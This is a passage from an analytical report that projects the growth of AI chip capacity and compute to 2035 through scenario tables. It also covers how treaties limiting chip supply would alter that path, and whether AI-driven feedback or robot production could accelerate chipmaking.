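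| Epoch AI | 2025 | 10 times the 2025 level in 2030 | Energy used in a year | 1.6x |

The growth factors in the first three rows assume 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, the figure *Europe 2031* uses, and treat each projection as an end-of-year level.

Epoch AI's forecast of 1.6x annual growth in energy is a fairer comparison with the other forecasts than its 2.3x, which looks far more optimistic only because it measures computing power. Starting from 30 gigawatts, growth of 1.6x a year leads to about 315 gigawatts in 2030, almost the same as the AI Futures Project's later forecast. Dividing 2.3 by 1.6 gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4x a year, which matches recent data.

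### Extending the trend

Epoch AI measures how fast something has grown, looks for the causes, and assumes that growth will continue unless there is a clear reason it can't. The report lists three developments that could break the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of AI research.

The method has predicted growth rates better than levels. The report expected AI data centres to use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030. If the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, that share averages 41 gigawatts. The 30 gigawatts of capacity at the start of 2026 would already draw 18 to 24 gigawatts on average, and if consumption grew 1.6x a year, it would pass 41 gigawatts in 2027.

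The report's projections also can't all continue far beyond 2030. In them, the largest training run uses 1,000 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2025, while installed capacity grows only 64-fold. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity while it was under way. Unless training runs also became longer, that share would have to rise to about 39% by 2030 and reach 100% a year or two later.

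### The logistic curve in *Europe 2031*

The AI Futures Project's forecast ended in 2030. According to the May draft of *Europe 2031*, its forecasters fitted a logistic curve to that forecast and extended it by a year, which gave 373 gigawatts for 2031. The June version keeps this number but no longer mentions the curve. It attributes the slowdown in growth to supply chain bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography.

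A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling:

stock = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the year in which the stock reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate = r × (1 − stock ÷ K)

The stock grows at 90% of its initial rate when it is at 10% of the ceiling, and at half its initial rate when it is at half the ceiling. The formula therefore guarantees a slowdown, and the data can only affect when it happens. The 1.25x growth in 2031 partly results from the choice of curve, so it isn't independent evidence that growth will slow.

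Early data also provide very little information about the ceiling. The next table shows two logistic curves that both start at 30 gigawatts and grow 2.2x in the first year.

| End of year | Ceiling of 500 GW | Ceiling of 5,000 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| 2026 | 66 | 66 |
| 2027 | 133 | 144 |
| 2028 | 232 | 308 |
| 2029 | 336 | 635 |
| 2030 | 415 | 1,220 |

After two years the curves are 8% apart, which is less than the uncertainty in most estimates of AI capacity, but by 2030 they differ by a factor of three.

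*Europe 2031* avoided the worst of this problem by fitting its curve to a forecast that already slowed down before 2030, and sensibly extended the curve by only one year. A logistic curve through 30 gigawatts in 2025, 300 in 2030 and 373 in 2031 has a ceiling of about 520 gigawatts. On that curve, the world would add 80 gigawatts in 2030 but only 13 in 2035, when nearly all new chips would replace old ones. There is no good reason to expect such a slowdown, so a forecast for 2035 needs another method.

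### Does lithography force the slowdown?

In *Europe 2031*, the stock of AI chips grows by 73 gigawatts in 2031. That is 37% of the 200 gigawatts a year that 700 EUV machines, Patel's figure, could support if they were used only for AI chips. Operators would also need perhaps 25 to 30 gigawatts to replace chips from 2026 as they wear out, which would raise AI's share of the machines' capacity to about half.

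EUV machines would limit growth to 1.25x only if makers of phones, PCs and other products kept about half of the machines, even though AI companies have been outbidding them. If AI chips took 75% of EUV capacity, the stock could grow about 1.4x in 2031.

If gigawatts grow 1.25x a year and efficiency improves at Dean's rate, computing power still grows about 1.7x a year, doubling in about 16 months.

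The 1.7x figure is slightly too high for the installed stock. The 1.35x improvement applies to new chips, and the average chip in use improves that fast only if operators keep replacing old ones. If they kept every old chip running, the stock's computing power would grow about 1.5x in 2031, because the additions would be small compared with the existing stock.

### Lower forecasts from energy and policy analysts

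Forecasts based on electricity demand or investment are much lower. The International Energy Agency forecasts that power demand from AI data centres will double by 2030, with $4 trillion in spending (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Doubling 30 gigawatts gives only 60. At roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, $4 trillion would buy 80 gigawatts on top of the original 30, for a total of about 110.

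Even the $4 trillion spending figure looks low. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 and will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. If the $4 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, they would have to cut their budgets after 2027 to stay within it.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, now expects US data centres of all kinds to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, according to James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. It had predicted 106 gigawatts seven months earlier, and about 78 in April 2025. *Europe 2031* gives the United States about 250 gigawatts of AI capacity alone in 2031. That much capacity would draw perhaps 150 to 200 gigawatts on average, so part of the gap may come from comparing capacity with average demand. But BloombergNEF's figure also covers ordinary data centres and is for four years later.

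Actual growth may exceed the forecasts of CSIS, a US think tank, even sooner. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* estimates that data-centre expansion will require 80 to 160 million H100-equivalents by 2030, drawing 40 to 90 gigawatts. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total sold will pass 80 million in 2027. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* models growth on past investment booms, such as the two-year dot-com boom and the five-year spread of the PC. Its most aggressive scenario has cumulative spending of $2.35 trillion by 2030, but Vanguard's figures for the large cloud companies alone add up to about $2.3 trillion for 2025 to 2027.

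These forecasts have been too low so far, but supply-chain forecasts mostly leave out who will pay. Reaching 300 gigawatts by the end of 2030 means adding 270 gigawatts in five years. That would cost about $8.6 trillion at $32 billion per gigawatt, the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, or $13.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. Analysts expect the large cloud companies to spend about $5.3 trillion over those years. Other buyers will contribute, but unless spending grows well beyond what analysts expect, the AI Futures Project's lower forecast is still too high.

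### A projection to 2035

A simple model can show what different assumptions imply for 2035. It has five inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents, 30 GW | Epoch AI's sales data; *Europe 2031* |
| Added in 2025 | 13 million H100-equivalents, 16 GW | Epoch AI's sales data; growth of 2.2x in gigawatts |
| Computing power per gigawatt of new chips | Grows 1.35x a year | Dean's estimate |
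| Chip life | Five years | Within Epoch AI's range of three to six |
| Growth in gigawatts added | 1.85x in 2026, then different in each case | 2.5x growth in computing power ÷ 1.35 |

Gigawatt figures here are for whole sites, and the model counts chips when companies sell them. Its figure for 2026 is 30 gigawatts of new capacity. This starting point is reasonable, since Patel's estimate of about 20 gigawatts in the United States would imply 26 to 28 worldwide. The doubling times below are for the computing power added each year.

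#### Recent growth continues

In this case, annual additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the rate since 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Computing power is measured in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | GW added | Computing power added | Stock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 32 | 52 | 9 months |
| 2027 | 55 | 81 | 130 | 9 months |
| 2028 | 101 | 200 | 330 | 9 months |
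| 2029 | 187 | 510 | 830 | 9 months |
| 2030 | 347 | 1,300 | 2,100 | 9 months |
| 2031 | 641 | 3,200 | 5,200 | 9 months |
| 2032 | 1,190 | 7,900 | 13,000 | 9 months |
| 2033 | 2,200 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 9 months |
| 2034 | 4,060 | 49,000 | 81,000 | 9 months |
| 2035 | 7,510 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 9 months |

This path fails well before 2035. By Patel's numbers, the EUV machines available in 2029 could make enough chips to draw about 160 gigawatts, less than the 187 gigawatts this path requires. By 2035, the chips added in a single year would need roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times as much electricity as the world uses today. If physical output could grow only 1.2x a year, efficiency would have to improve about 2.1x a year to keep computing power growing 2.5x a year.

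#### Gradual slowdown

In this projection, the gigawatts added each year grow 1.6x in 2027, 1.45x in 2028, 1.35x in 2029, 1.25x in 2030 and 1.2x a year after that. The 2027 figure reflects limits on packaging and memory. The 1.2x figure is slightly above Patel's figure of 1.16x for growth in EUV machines in 2030, because ASML has since raised its plans.

| Year | GW added | Computing power added | Stock | Doubling time |
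|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 32 | 52 | 9 months |
| 2027 | 47 | 70 | 120 | 11 months |
| 2028 | 69 | 140 | 260 | 12 months |
| 2029 | 93 | 250 | 500 | 14 months |
| 2030 | 116 | 420 | 910 | 16 months |
| 2031 | 139 | 680 | 1,600 | 17 months |
| 2032 | 167 | 1,100 | 2,600 | 17 months |
| 2033 | 200 | 1,800 | 4,300 | 17 months |
| 2034 | 240 | 2,900 | 6,900 | 17 months |
| 2035 | 288 | 4,700 | 11,000 | 17 months |

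The stock reaches about 350 gigawatts in 2030, between the AI Futures Project's two forecasts. The 116 gigawatts added that year would use 58% of the EUV capacity Patel expects, or 47% if ASML keeps expanding 30% a year.

Cost is the main reason to doubt this case. At $32 to $50 billion per gigawatt, the additions in 2030 would cost $3.7 to $5.8 trillion, or 2.5 to 4% of world output. That would require AI to earn far more money than it does now.

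#### Physical output flat after 2030

The path is the same until 2030, when chipmakers stop expanding but keep improving their designs.

| Year | GW added | Computing power added | Stock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 116 | 570 | 1,400 | 28 months |
| 2032 | 116 | 770 | 2,100 | 28 months |
| 2033 | 116 | 1,000 | 3,100 | 28 months |
| 2034 | 116 | 1,400 | 4,200 | 28 months |
| 2035 | 116 | 1,900 | 5,700 | 28 months |

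The stock levels off at about 580 gigawatts in 2034. Its computing power still grows 1.35x in 2035 because new chips replace much less efficient ones. After five years without growth in physical output, the world has about half as much computing power as in the gradual slowdown, but more than six times as much as in 2030.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time in the gradual slowdown, which has 11.2 billion H100-equivalents in 2035.

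| Input | Range | Stock in 2035 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts added in 2030 | 47 to 200 | 4.6 to 19.3 |
| Growth in gigawatts added after 2030 | 1.0x to 1.4x a year | 5.7 to 20.7 |
| Efficiency gains | 1.3x to 1.4x a year | 8.0 to 15.5 |
| Computing power added in 2025 | 20% lower to 20% higher | 9.0 to 13.4 |
| Chip life | 3 to 6 years | 9.4 to 11.6 |

Physical output affects the result most. The low value for 2030 assumes that output stops growing after 2027, which is roughly what would happen if cloud spending levelled off as analysts expect. The high value would require about 80% of all EUV capacity, even under ASML's larger plans. Combining the low values in the first two rows gives 2.3 billion H100-equivalents in 2035, and the high values give 36 billion.

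Efficiency has a narrower range only because past gains have been fairly steady. Its gains compound for all ten years, so an improvement of 1.25x a year instead of 1.35x would halve the 2035 stock, the same effect as freezing physical output in 2030. Such a slowdown is a real possibility because chip designers have nearly exhausted the gains from using number formats with fewer bits.

Uncertainty about today's stock, the focus of much of the work on sales data, matters little by comparison. A 20% error in the 2025 estimate leads to an error of only about 20% in the 2035 projection.

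### How a treaty could change the path

All three cases assume that governments let companies buy as many chips as they can. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends an international agreement that would limit these purchases. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

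The plan, called Plan A, would control the supply of chips but not stop it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the main steps are for the two countries to take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put all of them in data centres that each side can inspect.

This is more practical than it sounds because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment for them. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on the same fact. According to its Article VI, inspectors could monitor such a narrow supply chain fairly easily, and a secret copy of it would be hard to build.

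Computing power would keep growing under Plan A. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, the world might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the deal began. Over six years, that would be growth of 1.5x to 2.2x a year. The gradual slowdown falls within this range, with 22 times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2029.

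In the scenario, countries also limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and trading allowances. If the cap allowed computing power to double every year, it would have no effect on the gradual slowdown, in which the stock grows only 1.6x to 1.7x a year after 2030. It would matter only if chip production grew much faster.

Other proposals would restrict chips more directly. Some critics of Plan A would rather limit the supply of computing power and let algorithm research continue at the slower pace that scarce hardware allows. One guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It allows chip production to continue under monitoring, but lists a shutdown of new production as an alternative.

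The effect of a limit would depend heavily on the unit it is set in. The next table shows the gradual slowdown scenario under different rules that start at the end of 2029, when the stock is 0.5 billion H100-equivalents.

| Rule from the end of 2029 | Stock in 2035 (billions) | Compared with 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11.2 | 22x |
| Gigawatts added each year can't rise | 4.5 | 9x |
| Computing power added each year can't rise | 1.25 | 2.5x |
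| No new chips | 0 | All chips retired by the end of 2034 |

Inspectors can count wafers and measure power fairly easily, but a treaty that froze only the number of wafers or gigawatts would still allow a ninefold increase in computing power, because chips would keep improving. Even a complete halt to chip production would reduce computing power slowly. Three years later, 77% of the 2029 stock would still be working, and owners who couldn't buy replacements would probably keep their chips for longer than five years.

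The main argument for limiting the supply of AI chips is that a growing stock makes a broken treaty more dangerous, since both sides could resume the race with far more hardware. To reduce this danger, Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. Each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's sites without attacking the other's territory.

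Kokotajlo wants this to return both countries to where they were before the deal. But if chips last five years, all those made before the deal would have worn out by the end of 2034, and destroying everything newer would leave almost nothing. The treaty would have to exempt enough replacements to preserve the 2029 level of computing power. Without an exemption, each side would lose far more if the deal collapsed, which might deter cheating but would also make the deal harder to accept.

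Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%. That is too low to build into a central forecast, but high enough that a forecast for 2035 should allow for limits other than factories and budgets. Smaller measures might not change the world's total computing power at all. For example, Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research, which would slow AI development without reducing the number of chips.

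## Whether AI could speed up chip production

The projections to 2035 all assume that people will keep designing the chips, running the fabs and building new ones. If AI took over much of this work, it could improve chip designs, increase the output of existing fabs, or speed up the construction of fabs and tools. Better designs would probably help soonest, but only faster construction could keep raising the number of wafers produced.

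### Where AI could help, and how soon

| Use of AI | What increases | Likely delay | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Computing power per wafer | 1–2 years | Physical limits of silicon chips |
| Tuning existing fabs | Working chips per fab | A few months to 2 years | A yield of 100% and the speed of the machines |
| Building fabs and tools | Wafers | 3–6 years | Materials, energy and sites |

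The delays are rough estimates based on current lead times. They run from when AI can do the work to when output rises noticeably.

Even if AI cut the time needed to design a leading chip from a year or more to a few weeks, making and packaging the first chips would still take several months. But a better design doesn't require a new factory. If AI raised the yearly gain in computing power per gigawatt from 1.35x to 1.5x after 2030, the chips made in 2035 would have 1.7 times as much computing power per gigawatt as in the gradual slowdown.

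Better yields would increase chip output, but only up to a limit. A fab that raises its die yield from 70% to 90% gets 29% more chips from the same wafers, and could then gain at most another 11%. TSMC's packaging yields have even less room to improve, since they have already passed 98%. AI might do more by shortening the year or two that a new process usually spends at low yields.

Faster construction would shorten only part of the wait for a new fab. Even if robots had put up the walls of TSMC's second Arizona fab overnight, installing and tuning the machines would still have taken a year and a half or more.

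Measured gains from AI in chipmaking are hard to find. ASML says its partnership with the French AI developer Mistral will let it build AI into its products to raise their productivity and its customers' yields, according to TipRanks' *ASML reports Q3 EPS EUR 5.49 vs EUR 5.28 last year*. This is an aim, without a figure for the expected gains. Industry-wide data don't show an effect either. Computing power per watt grew about 1.4x in the year to late 2025, close to its earlier rate. AI tools may have helped designers maintain that pace as the work got harder, but they haven't visibly raised it.

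### When feedback makes growth accelerate

More computing power can run more AI workers, who can then help to produce more computing power. This is a feedback loop, but a loop alone doesn't make growth accelerate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note for the think tank Forethought, give the condition. They ask how many times output doubles when the total effort put in so far doubles, and call this number r. If some of the output always goes back in as new effort, then:

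yearly increase in total effort = k × (total effort)^r

Here k is a constant. Each doubling of effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates only if r is above 1. The table starts from a hypothetical first doubling of 24 months.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 28 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
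| 1.2 | 24 months | 21 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 3 months | 11 days |

For chip technology, which includes research at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, Davidson and colleagues start from a historical r of about 5. Thinking makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs, which cuts r to 3. Better hardware also lets developers train more capable models, which might double r to 6. They then reduce r to about 4 because the easiest improvements are made first, and further because some experts think current chips are near their limits. They estimate about a 65% chance that this loop alone would accelerate progress. The adjustments are very rough, but r stays at about 2 even without the doubling.

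In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which makes r equal to 1. Better robots would raise r above 1, while scarcer raw materials would lower it. Davidson and colleagues think there is about an 80% chance that this loop would accelerate progress.

That 80% figure applies only once robots can do all the work of building chip factories, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. It also doesn't indicate how fast growth would be, since a rise from 5% a year to 6% would count as acceleration.

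Davidson and colleagues combine the loops by adding their r values, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% if AI improves only software, 75% if it also improves chip technology, and 90% if it also takes over chip production.

### Inputs and delays that break the loop

The formula works only if every important input grows along with output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that output can grow faster than exponentially if reinvestment can expand all the inputs and doubling them more than doubles output. Growth can slow below exponential if one input stops expanding.

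For example, suppose that doubling a chip industry's robots and lithography machines together multiplies output by 2.3, while doubling the robots alone multiplies it by only 1.9. Growth accelerates if the industry can get enough lithography machines, but if ASML can't supply more of them, adding robots brings diminishing returns.

A fast feedback loop in another sector, such as software, could make up for a weak one in chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve each other, with higher output also funding more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, output still goes to infinity within six years.

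Real output can't do that, because nobody can design, make and install a new generation of chips in 11 days, as the last row of the table above would require. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that many growth models miss this limit because they treat feedback as continuous. Ord calls the time needed to complete a feedback loop once its generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date.

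Ord illustrates the effect of shrinking delays with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI does the research that makes computers faster, and faster computers speed up the AI. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, computers are only 16 times as fast after four years.

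According to Ord, AI's generation time ranges from seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for improving its training, to decades for designing a successor to EUV lithography. He thinks growth would probably speed up as AI replaced slow human work, then settle at a faster but steady rate once the loop could get no shorter. That seems right for chips, where even the shortest possible loop is long.

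### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Estimates of an "industrial explosion" assume that AI and robots could replace all human labour. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast the economy could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made. The calculation uses data on equipment and US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year with no new technology.

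Suppose, to simplify the calculation, that there is only one kind of capital, that it takes $1.20 of machines and buildings to make $1 of new ones each year, and that 8% of the stock wears out annually. The stock then grows at 1 ÷ 1.2 − 0.08 = 75% per year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in 11 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no workers to run the extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

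Robots would hardly slow this down because they would be cheap compared with human workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, similarly concludes that the robot population could double in months even if the robots' own earnings had to fund the growth.

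Binder's result also holds under some less favourable assumptions. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the more technical version, making robots and computing ten times as expensive raises the doubling time to just over two years at current rates of equipment use. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* falls to four to eight months if production methods are better suited to robots.

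All these figures are for an economy already rebuilt around making machines. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in the next two. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, outside investment could start the growth sooner but wouldn't change its long-run rate.

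It is much less clear that chip production could keep up. The tables describe 2017, before fabs used EUV machines in volume production, and they group cutting-edge processors with simpler chips. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader suggests that leading-edge chips could become the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. The series' reply is that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that expanding production can compensate for long lead times, with the caveat that the problem could be hidden within a larger sector.

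Long construction times matter more when growth is fast, because capital sits unused while the rest of the economy multiplies. If the growth rate without delays is 0.79 a year, the central figure in Part 1 for equipment running close to flat out, a simple correction is:

growth rate × e^(growth rate × delay) = 0.79

The delay is about half the construction time, since builders spend the money gradually. The table applies it to all capital.

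| Construction time | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 2 years | 17 months |
| 4 years | 22 months |

Even if fabs take four years to build, output could therefore double in under two years, provided all the equipment were available. An industry made up only of chip fabs would probably grow more slowly, because fabs need unusually expensive machines. Still, long construction times alone don't rule out growth well above the 1.2x a year in the gradual slowdown. The scarcity of specialised tools is a better reason to doubt that production could grow that fast.

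An industrial explosion could also start without many more AI chips. Part 1 estimates that replacing one worker takes 0.23 quadrillion operations per second, averaged over the year. An H100 can do almost 2 quadrillion, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could in principle replace about 170 million workers. This figure is only rough, because it depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. But it means that robots and ordinary factories could multiply for some time while leading-edge fabs lagged behind.

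### Why the first few years may bring little

A much lower estimate is based on the work done inside a fab. It assumes AI that does all office work at ten times human speed and also has capable humanoid robots. With such AI, the growth rate of chip manufacturing would rise by only 20 to 30% in the first two to three years. Production of leading-edge chips would grow about 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%, and after three years output would be 8 to 11% higher than without the AI.

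The main reason is that engineers have to tune a process on real wafers. A wafer takes months to pass through the fab, and a change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Some problems appear only at full production volume. Simulations can't yet predict all of these problems, so a fab has to run wafers, study the failures and try again.

If each round takes three months in the fab and one month of analysis by engineers, AI that does the analysis ten times as fast would cut it to three days. The whole round would shrink from 4 months to 3.1, so learning would be only 29% faster.

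Humanoid robots would add little inside these fabs, which already move and process wafers automatically. The people who work there mostly maintain and repair the machines, and mistakes in that work are expensive. Robots could help more with construction and toolmaking, but ASML would still need time to assemble and test its machines.

One figure used to support this case, that ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a quarter, is wrong. ASML gives its capacity as around 65 for the whole of 2026. The quarterly figure probably comes from sales of all types of lithography machine, since ASML (2025) reported selling 67 new ones in the second quarter of 2025 and 66 in the third. The mistake makes EUV machines look four times as plentiful as they are, so correcting it strengthens the argument that they are scarce. The correction doesn't affect the 20 to 30% figure, which is a judgement about growth rates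 and doesn't depend on the number of machines.

The 14% baseline is a bigger problem, because ASML's plans imply that the number of installed EUV machines will grow about 25% a year through 2028 without help from advanced AI. The company is expanding this fast because customers want more machines. Suppliers would have an even stronger reason to expand if AI could do most human work.

The estimate may also understate the value of intelligence. In the example above, AI speeds up the analysis, but the fab still needs the same number of rounds. If AI also chose the experiments well enough to halve that number, the fab would learn about 2.6 times as fast as before. Halving it doesn't seem far-fetched, because fabs can run many experiments at once, but nobody has shown it at a leading-edge fab.

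Binder argues that workers freed by AI could ease bottlenecks in human work by moving to the tasks that still need people. If that were one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks most people can learn quickly, but helps less with rare skills, such as making the mirrors in EUV machines. AI would have to learn those skills or find another way to make the mirrors.

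The sceptical estimate and Binder's mostly cover different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table shows, for four hypothetical cases, how much physical chip output would grow once capable AI and robots arrive.

| Case | After 3 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI: 1.2x a year | 1.7x | 4.3x |
| Growth rate 25% higher: 1.25x a year | 2.0x | 6.0x |
| 1.2x a year for 4 years, then doubling every 2 years | 1.7x | 8.3x |
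| 1.2x a year for 4 years, then doubling every year | 1.7x | 33x |

Three years after the necessary AI and robots arrive, an industrial explosion would not yet have reached chip production, so a small improvement in existing fabs would add more output. By the eighth year, the explosion would add far more. If the AI and robots arrived at the end of 2027, the explosion would therefore make a large difference by 2035. If they arrived in 2031, even the most explosive case would add nothing by 2035, though better chip designs could still help. The effect in the first three years is more likely to be modest, and that would be weak evidence about later years.

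### How fast factories can make robots

Automated construction needs large numbers of robots, which factories have to make first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates current robot output and looks for the limits on expanding it.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
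| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth rate for humanoids is very high, but it is the least reliable because output started from almost nothing. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't do much useful work yet. The rate for quadrupeds is a better guide because customers use them for inspection and security.

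Denain and Rivière studied wartime production to see what a sudden rise in demand could do. US fighter plane production grew 1.25x a year before the Second World War and 2.8x a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.3x to 1.9x a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as high. A similar shock would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadruped robots and 10–16 months for the established types of robot.

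These cases are encouraging for robots but probably less so for chips. Car factories could switch to building tanks and planes, while no other industry has spare factories that could make EUV machines. ASML is also responding to a demand shock already, so its current plans include part of any wartime-style increase.

New robot factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs about six. This limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 level. Very dexterous hands could more than triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

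Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. Most of 2028 would go to building factories.

Reducers are also far easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres, and they don't need clean rooms. If robots take about three years to reach the millions even under these favourable conditions, leading-edge chip production is unlikely to grow faster.

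Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and workers run everything and leave out robots that build other robots. Their figures could therefore be too low, though less so for the early years, when few capable robots would exist.

Even the lower figure of 1.5 million robots might be enough for building fabs. By their estimate, 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant would take only about 40,000 construction workers. Once robots can do the work, their number should soon matter less than the supply of specialised machines to put in the fabs.

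### Signs that AI is speeding up production

Construction times and the human labour needed per unit of output are better evidence of whether feedback has started than chip output or prices. High prices and larger budgets can also make output grow faster, as they did in 2023. Prices wouldn't be conclusive either, because Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first as investors compete for machinery.

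| Stage | Current level | Possible sign of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A year or longer per leading chip; computing power per watt up about 1.4x a year | Designs finished in a few months; gains above 1.6x a year for several years without a change in number format |
| Process tuning | Usually a year or two to reach good yields | New processes reach good yields after far fewer test runs |
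| EUV machines | About 65 a year, with 110 possible in 2028 | Over 200 a year within two years, without a similar rise in staff |
| New fabs | 4–5 years from an empty site | Under 2 years, including the machines |
| Robots | 16,000 humanoids in 2025 | Millions a year, with robots doing much of the work in robot and tool factories |

The thresholds are judgements. Faster chip design would show only that AI was raising computing power per wafer. The number of EUV machines is probably the most useful sign of feedback in physical output, because many separate suppliers would have to expand together to increase it.

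Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for training new models. Chip companies could similarly publish the time from the start of a design to the first chips in operation. If that time kept shrinking, the loop would be speeding up. But Ord also warns against reading too much into a short run of rising growth rates, since growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months doesn't mean that growth is heading for infinity.

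## How chip growth enters forecasts of transformative AI

Most forecasts of transformative AI depend on the computing power of the leading developers. Their computing power can grow faster than the world's supply as long as their share of that supply keeps rising. A slowdown in this growth would barely change a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2028, but it could add many years to a forecast that it will arrive in the late 2030s.

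### From world supply to one developer

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* splits a developer's growth into two factors:

growth in a developer's computing power = growth in the world stock × growth in the developer's share

Each year in the forecast, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25x and the leading company's share of it grows 1.5x, so the company's computing power grows about 3.4x. Dean used OpenAI as the example, with 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024 and 20% at the end of 2027.

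OpenAI has so far grown faster than this. It disclosed that the data centres it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. Power capacity grew about 3x a year, and more efficient chips account for the rest.

Even so, the leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of their use with the 16 million H100-equivalents it thinks were operating worldwide.

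| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of the world's operating stock |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | at least 1 million | at least 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab | about 2.4 million | about 15% |

The last row is the least certain, because Google and Meta also use their chips for other work. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs many chips to choose the posts and adverts its users see.

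The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, so they can raise their shares quickly by outbidding other tenants, even if the world total doesn't grow. In 2026, for example, Anthropic greatly increased its computing power by agreeing to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

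### When a rising share stops helping

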